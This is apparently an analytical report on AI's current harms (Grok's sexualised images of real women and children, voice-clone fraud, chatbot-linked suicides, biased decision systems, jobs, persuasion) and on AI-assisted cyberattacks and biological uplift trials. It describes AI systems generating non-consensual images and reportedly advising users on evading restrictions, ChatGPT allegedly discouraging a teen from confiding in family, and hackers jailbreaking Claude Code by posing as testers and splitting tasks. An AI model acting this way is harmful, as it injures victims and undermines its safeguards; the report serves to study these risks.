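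International bodies provide better evidence for the charge of distraction. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and the fourth concerned democracy, rights and fairness. The International AI Safety Report covered bias and privacy in 2025 but dropped them in 2026. There may be good reasons for this focus, since catastrophes cross borders and national regulators can deal with discrimination. But Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that America's public-interest regulators no longer function and that the press's obsession with doomsday hides this. If he is right, harms that international bodies leave to national regulators may get no attention.

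It is harder to judge whether Coefficient Giving's $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 took money from other causes. Public alarm about extinction surged in spring 2023, but it evidently didn't stop donors from funding work on AI's present effects. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to such work, though they set no timetable. These figures can't show what donors would have given otherwise, and nobody seems to have measured that.

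The two kinds of work also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse, so reducing it would serve both causes. But donors still have to choose when no single project serves both, as with compensation for wrongful arrests and research on superintelligence. Donors will soon have more to spend. Guggenheim reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of whom were about to become very rich, were exploring where to give their money. If most of it goes to preventing catastrophe, the imbalance will grow, but the donations will count as a distraction only if the employees would otherwise have spent the money on present harms.

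## Harms that have already happened

Critics who call extinction talk a distraction are right that AI already harms people. Sexual deepfakes, some kinds of fraud and errors by automated decision systems have identifiable victims, and AI's role is fairly clear. It is harder to show that chatbots have caused suicides. Researchers still disagree about whether AI has put many people out of work, and about how much it can change political opinions outside experiments.

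### When AI counts as the cause

A harm that involved AI might have happened without it, so AI's involvement alone doesn't show that it caused the harm. If a scammer uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email, the victim might have believed the misspelt version too. If AI played a part in 100 frauds and 70 of them would have succeeded anyway, AI accounts for 30 extra frauds. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, so they have to estimate it from comparisons, such as the same place before and after a tool became available.

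A harm can also have several necessary causes, as Kimberlee Williams's arrest did, so showing that the software was necessary doesn't excuse the police.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely heavily on news reports. They are good for learning what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does, which also depends on how many times people used a system. If reported incidents rise from 100 to 200 while uses rise from one billion to four billion, the count doubles but the rate halves. Counts also rise when journalists take more interest in AI, and they leave out victims who never learn that AI was involved. A single entry may cover anything from one arrest to millions of images.

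### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person. The largest known burst of sexual deepfakes came from Grok, a chatbot with a public account on Elon Musk's social network X. Grok's developer, then called xAI, is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk drew attention to the feature by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini. In the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

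The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced the most widely quoted estimate of how many were sexual. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the method. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and used an AI tool to help identify the sexualised ones. About 65% qualified, and 101 images were sexualised pictures of children. CCDH then scaled these results up to the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in the period:

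0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million sexualised images

(101 ÷ 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children

The second figure is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates CCDH's finding by citing "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, so some images may fall outside the legal definition of abuse material.

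A more serious limit is that CCDH did not look at the users' requests, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of people who don't exist, and is not a count of victims. Some victims are identifiable, however. One user had Grok turn a girl's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini, and the post was still on X on 15 January.

Other estimates are lower but still very large. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They aimed to be conservative and did not count men or children. AI Forensics separately analysed more than 20,000 images for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing.

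AI was clearly a cause here. People made fake nudes long before Grok, but one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes hosted only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok took no skill to use and gave each picture an instant audience. The number of images fell sharply when X restricted the feature to paying users in early January, which is good evidence that most of them would not have existed without Grok. xAI's decisions were an equally necessary cause. Virginia alleges that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" that most major developers use (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*).

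Governments reacted quickly, but most legal consequences are still to come. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that Britain's media regulator opened a case on 12 January and narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom has made no finding but can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A European Commission investigation is also undecided. Vergnolle notes that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which assessed Grok.

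Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws over Grok's generation of non-consensual sexual images. SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The states allege that Grok can still make such images despite new restrictions, and that it gives users advice on getting round them (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026). In a Reuters investigation, Grok produced sexualised pictures even after users said that the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

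On 2 December 2026, the European Union banned AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against creating such material. The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but the result suggests that a ban will do little until national authorities enforce it.

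### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Voice-cloning software can learn to imitate a person from a short recording. A scammer can type a message claiming to need money after a car accident, for example, and the software will speak it in the voice of the victim's grandson. Similar tools produce video. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong was suspicious of a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer. The employee stopped doubting it after a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, and the employee sent the criminals about $25 million. AI was probably necessary for this scam, because the message alone had not worked.

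The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). In 2025 the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime. The table combines the FBI's totals with the AI-related losses in PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*.

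| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. AI-related investment fraud often uses fake videos of celebrities or executives recommending a scheme. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to scams that use a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in trouble. That is less than 1% of all reported losses to AI-related fraud, though these scams are probably the best-known kind.

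These figures leave out a lot of AI fraud. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if the person who files it mentions AI, so it misses cases where the victim didn't realise AI was used. Many victims also tell nobody. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says that reported fraud losses of all kinds are probably only a fraction of actual losses. The FBI did not track AI separately before 2025, so its figures can't show whether AI fraud is growing.

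The figures may also overstate AI's role in some cases. Victims may suspect AI where there was none, and some scams that used AI might have worked without it. The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, mostly because AI-related complaints are more often about investment fraud, where losses are large even without AI. The gap is therefore weak evidence that AI makes scams more effective. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 with AI and $118,000 overall. The $893 million measures losses in which the victim noticed or suspected AI, so it is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the damage AI has caused.

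### Chatbots and people in distress

Several families say that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide. They say chatbots are always available and tend to agree with their users, so a person in despair may withdraw from other people while the chatbot reinforces the despair. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that safeguards can weaken in very long conversations.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the product was defective and had drawn him into a dependent relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling did not decide whether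 her claims were true. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him at length, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

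These cases are unusual because investigators can read the chat logs and see what the system told the person. They can tell from the logs that a reply was dangerous, but not what the person would have done after a better reply or with no chatbot at all. Both sides' accounts of Raine's case could be largely accurate, since a bad reply may make things worse for someone who is already at serious risk.

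In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Another 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These numbers are alarming, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About 5% of American adults report having serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who do. The 1.2 million figure is compatible with ChatGPT harming people, comforting them or making no difference. Such conversations are also a small share of all conversations, so even an accurate detection system will flag many people by mistake. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different chatbots or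 none.

In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but that may be because lonely people use it more. The experiment was also far too small to detect an effect on suicide, which is rare.

Companies can reduce the danger without waiting for proof of causation. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of replies that met its own standard from 77% to 91% in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, which means the earlier version had failed in nearly a quarter of them.

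### Errors by automated decision systems

Automated systems also harm people who never chose to use them. In the United States, fourteen wrongful arrests are known to have followed a false face recognition match. Most of them would not have happened without AI, because police had no other reason to suspect someone who merely resembled the culprit. The count includes only cases that became public. Police forces do not generally publish how many searches they run or how many arrests follow, so nobody can calculate how often the technology leads to a wrongful arrest.

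In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. The software has improved since then, but it can still confuse people who look alike.

A system can discriminate without any information about race. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that helped American hospitals decide which patients should get extra care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). It measured each patient's need by predicting how much they would cost. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it selected automatically, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure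 would have been 46.5% without the bias.

This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers could compare each patient's score with medical records and trace the gap to a single design choice. The study does not show how many patients became sicker as a result. Doctors could add patients to the programme themselves, but this corrected only a small part of the gap.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. Some fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The authority had used a self-learning program to choose which claims to inspect, and the program counted a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. AI was only part of the cause, because the program influenced whom officials investigated, while a harsh law and the officials who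 applied it turned small paperwork mistakes into ruinous debts.

### Jobs

Surveys suggest that most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, but studies have found little effect so far on total employment. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale compared how quickly Americans were moving between occupations with how quickly they did so after earlier technologies arrived. It found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. It found almost no effect on either, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

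Young workers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison controlled for changes that affected everyone at a company, so a bad year for one employer can't explain the result.

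*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) found a similar pattern. Companies that had adopted AI employed fewer junior staff than comparable companies, mostly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. In March 2026, economists at Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but some evidence that young people were finding fewer jobs in exposed occupations. Anthropic sells AI, so its finding about unemployment deserves extra scrutiny, though the other studies are consistent with it.

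These results are compatible. Suppose young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers. If their employment falls by 13%, total employment falls by about 0.26%, which is too little to stand out from normal fluctuations.

It is less certain that AI caused the fall. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes would hit beginners in software hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the pattern remained when they left out technology companies, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. The studies mostly cover AI tools from 2025 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about the effect of the agents companies use now. If AI is the cause, the people it harmed will be hard to identify, because people who can't get a first job seldom learn why.

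### Persuasion

The worry about AI persuasion is that governments, political campaigns or scammers could use it to change minds on a scale that human persuaders can't match. Persuasion is not a harm in itself, since people can be persuaded of true things.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI model or a person then tried to persuade them in a text chat, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, and they rated the policy again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

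The elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies they would argue for, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

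| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI did better mainly because it could supply far more facts and claims than a human can type. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Current models therefore seem to have no special psychological power over people.

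In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children. This result may be more relevant to fraud than to elections, because many scams are also text conversations that end in a payment. But the canvassers had to work in writing, so the experiment does not show how AI compares with a skilled fundraiser working in person.

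These results do not translate directly to a real campaign. A party would first have to get voters to start a conversation with its chatbot and stay in it, whereas the participants had signed up for one. Its opponents could also use AI, and some of the effect might fade before election day.

A different danger is that a company or government could secretly slant an assistant that people use every day. The experiments on policy opinions are weak evidence of how well this would work, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave AI a whole conversation to argue for one policy, while a slanted assistant would have few chances to persuade someone who mostly asks about recipes and spreadsheets.

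A campaign's total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. Suppose a party persuades 1% of voters to talk with its openly partisan chatbot, and each moves by 13 points, about what AI achieved in Hackenburg's first experiment. The average voter moves by 0.13 points. If a covertly slanted assistant moves each person by only 1 point but reaches 30% of voters, the average voter moves by 0.3 points, more than twice as much. The audience sizes and the 1-point effect are invented, and a small change on an opinion scale may not change anyone's vote. But covert persuasion could matter even if its effect on each person is small, and the few companies with very popular assistants are best placed to attempt it.

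## Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Almost anyone can make a sexual deepfake or clone a voice. Far fewer people can break into a well-defended computer network, and fewer still could make a biological weapon. One of the main arguments about misuse is that AI will supply the missing skill:

1. AI models have the skills that a serious attack requires.
2. People with harmful aims can get access to those models.
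3. A lack of skill was what held these people back.
4. Defences will not keep up.
5. So AI will lead to more attacks, or to worse ones.

The evidence for this argument is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Hackers using AI have already broken into real organisations, but there is no well-documented biological attack in which an AI model gave essential help.

### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

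In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers posed as staff of a security firm testing a client's defences and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Claude Code automated 80–90% of the operation, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers breached a few of their targets, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

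This harm has occurred, but the 80–90% is Anthropic's estimate, and some security researchers complained that the company published too little technical detail for others to check it. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to verify its results. A state-sponsored group presumably had skilled hackers already, so AI may have saved them a lot of work without enabling them to do anything new.

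The same seems to be true of more recent attacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers have hit organisations in several sectors using AI agents with software originally designed for testing defences. One such program was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. But the NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the agents' tools provided no ability that a typical attacker would lack.

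These attacks were limited more by a shortage of skilled labour than by a lack of skill. If a gang of hackers can attack three organisations a month by hand and 30 with AI agents, the damage can increase tenfold even if nobody in the gang learns a new technique. The argument still holds with this change, but it predicts many more ordinary attacks, not necessarily a new kind of attack.

### What the strongest models can do

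The strongest models make new kinds of attack more plausible, and developers have been reluctant to release them without restrictions. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations instead of the public, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). Anthropic warned that the model might be able to power cyberattacks, and wanted software makers to look for weaknesses in their own products first. According to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

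People may suspect marketing when a company calls its own model too dangerous to release, so tests by outsiders are valuable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network in which AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed.

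GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). The median attack time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in the title was the fastest run.

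The conditions of the test matter a great deal, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own* (2026) describes them in detail:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began like an attacker who already had a foothold.
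- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no real users.

The result therefore measures capability. It does not show whether a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company, or whether the models could avoid detection. However, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than this test could reveal. The models also did original research, forming hypotheses about the network and building their own tools to test them, which AISI had not seen in tests on its earlier networks. This is evidence that AI is starting to provide skill as well as labour.

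GPT-6 Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank payments, passwords and private messages on the internet. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. If someone finds a shortcut for one of them, every system that relies on that problem becomes less secure at once, however carefully its owners have maintained it.

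Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two such advances, which its researchers made using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by both companies (Anthropic, 2026), they say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

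The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are. American agencies have backed the companies, but their two notices of 2 December differ in tone. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three agencies jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency, one of the three, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if an attack is not yet practical but could become so. The companies are also acting as if they believe the threat is real. They now plan to replace their own cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

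The discoveries demonstrate a capability, but expert researchers helped make them, and nobody has reported an attack that uses them. The danger is that someone else could make the same discoveries. The companies note that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and quote cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries. This is plausible because two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, though not necessarily the same ones.

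### Whether attackers can get access

Developers can make their models harder to misuse. They monitor accounts, reserve the strongest abilities for approved users and train models to refuse harmful requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers because the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold.

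These safeguards are improving but still let some requests through. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The model refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, someone who makes ten has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). The real chance may be much lower, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. But a serious attack involves many requests, and the hackers of 2025 showed that people can disguise each one.

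Attackers can also avoid the safeguards entirely. The NCSC attributes the recent rise in attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. A developer that has published an open model cannot monitor how people use their copies or take the copies back. Open models also keep improving, so restricting the best model delays attackers' access to its abilities but probably doesn't prevent it. How much the delay helps depends on how defenders use the time.

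### Whether defenders can keep up

The strongest objection to the argument about cyberattacks is that defenders use the same tools as attackers and are in some ways better placed to benefit from them. A software company can examine its own code before release, while an outsider may have to work without it. If AI finds a flaw and the company fixes it, the fix protects every customer who installs the update. There is plenty of evidence for this objection.

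The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using AI models to look for mistakes in the configuration of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of autumn 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, cited this figure as evidence that AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever.

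Cryptographers can benefit too. Experts were already moving the internet to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. According to OpenAI and Anthropic, the new standards don't share the weaknesses that their models found. In a July post reproduced by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that this is an excellent time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because it can test the new methods before everyone depends on them. He is optimistic only if AI doesn't undermine all of the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on. Switching to the new standards also won't protect encrypted data that someone has already copied and can decrypt later.

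The main difficulty for defenders is that once a flaw is found, somebody has to install the update on every affected machine, and a hospital may hesitate if the update could interrupt its equipment. An attacker who crashes the same equipment has much less to lose. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The attacks since then fit this view. If they exploited only familiar weaknesses, finding new flaws faster would not have stopped them.

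British officials said in September, and again on 3 November, that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise. It is too early to tell whether it will last. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). That prediction goes further than the evidence so far, and some of the companies that signed the letter sell security products. The companies also said in the letter that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

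All of these attacks began with a person's instruction. AI agents have also broken into computers without being told to, which is a different problem from misuse.

### Biological uplift and how researchers measure it

For biological weapons, the central question is whether AI gives people "uplift", meaning an improvement in their ability to do something beyond what other available tools allow. A chatbot's answer may be alarming but provide no uplift if the same information is in a library book.

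The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, then compare the two groups' results. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% with it, the model has doubled the success rate, or raised it by ten percentage points. Both figures are useful, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is also a doubling but adds only 0.1 percentage points. Researchers use written plans, test questions or safe laboratory tasks as substitutes for making a weapon.

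In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would seriously help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic did so in May when it released Claude Opus 4, adding programs that detect and block dangerous biological content and making the model harder to steal. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to take precautions. These decisions show that the companies took the risk seriously, but they don't establish that the models could have helped someone make a weapon.

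One reason for concern was that models had begun to beat experts on difficult questions. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked about practical problems in virology laboratories, which researchers usually learn to solve through experience. Expert virologists scored an average of 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, even with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

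### What the trials found

Two early trials found little evidence that language models help people prepare biological attacks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan an attack as an exercise, with or without a language model, and experts judged how viable the plans were. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students.

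Later trials used better models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes another, in which novices worked on a range of biology problems at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the only one of the five trials that involved laboratory work. In it, 153 novices recruited in the summer of 2025 attempted tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus.

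| Trial | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Planning an attack | No statistically significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written questions | Gains of 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Written plan | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Problems solved at a computer | Novices 4.16 times as accurate with a model |
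| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks with a model and 6.6% without |

The written results improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but the trials used different tasks, so the improvement can't be read as a trend. Anthropic's groups were small, with a margin of error of 13 points on each score, but chance can't easily explain the gap. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed, despite the safeguards.

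In the laboratory, however, four of the 77 people with a model completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without one. This null result does not prove that models are useless in a laboratory, because so few people finished that even ten successes in the model group would not have been a statistically significant improvement. People with a model did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large uplift from those models unlikely, but is compatible with a moderate one or none.

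### From answers to laboratory work

These results differ mainly because someone can know the steps of a laboratory procedure and still be unable to carry them out. Materials become contaminated, equipment works unpredictably, and a beginner may not notice that an early step has failed until weeks later. Much of a scientist's skill is in handling materials and seeing when something has gone wrong, which is hard to explain in writing. Specialists call this tacit knowledge.

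History suggests that a lack of skill does hold people back. In the early 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members with scientific training, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. It killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a chemical weapon instead. By contrast, the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory. These cases also suggest that the missing skill is largely practical, the kind at which AI has the weakest record.

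Some experts think tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than it seems. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people can learn difficult technical work from good written guidance. A model can also help a beginner work out why a step failed, which a book cannot do. The virology test indicates that models had much of the relevant knowledge by 2025. Today's models are considerably stronger than those in the laboratory trial, so a new trial might find more uplift. Until researchers run one, the claim that current models could guide a novice through the work is a projection.

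The participants in the laboratory trial had a working lab, which a real attacker would have to find or build. But they were not obsessed with success, whereas a determined group could spend years on the problem and include a trained biologist. Trials with novices provide little evidence of how much AI would help someone with that training.

### Where the two risks differ

Attackers can easily repeat a digital attack and find out within minutes whether it worked. Biological work is slow, requires physical supplies and may expose the people doing it. AI can therefore transform hacking without doing the same for biological attacks. Safeguards are easier to justify for biology than for hacking. A request to find a flaw in a program may come from a criminal or from the programmer who has to fix it, so a model that refuses everyone also hinders defenders. Few people have a legitimate need for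 the most dangerous biological information, and developers can check who they are.

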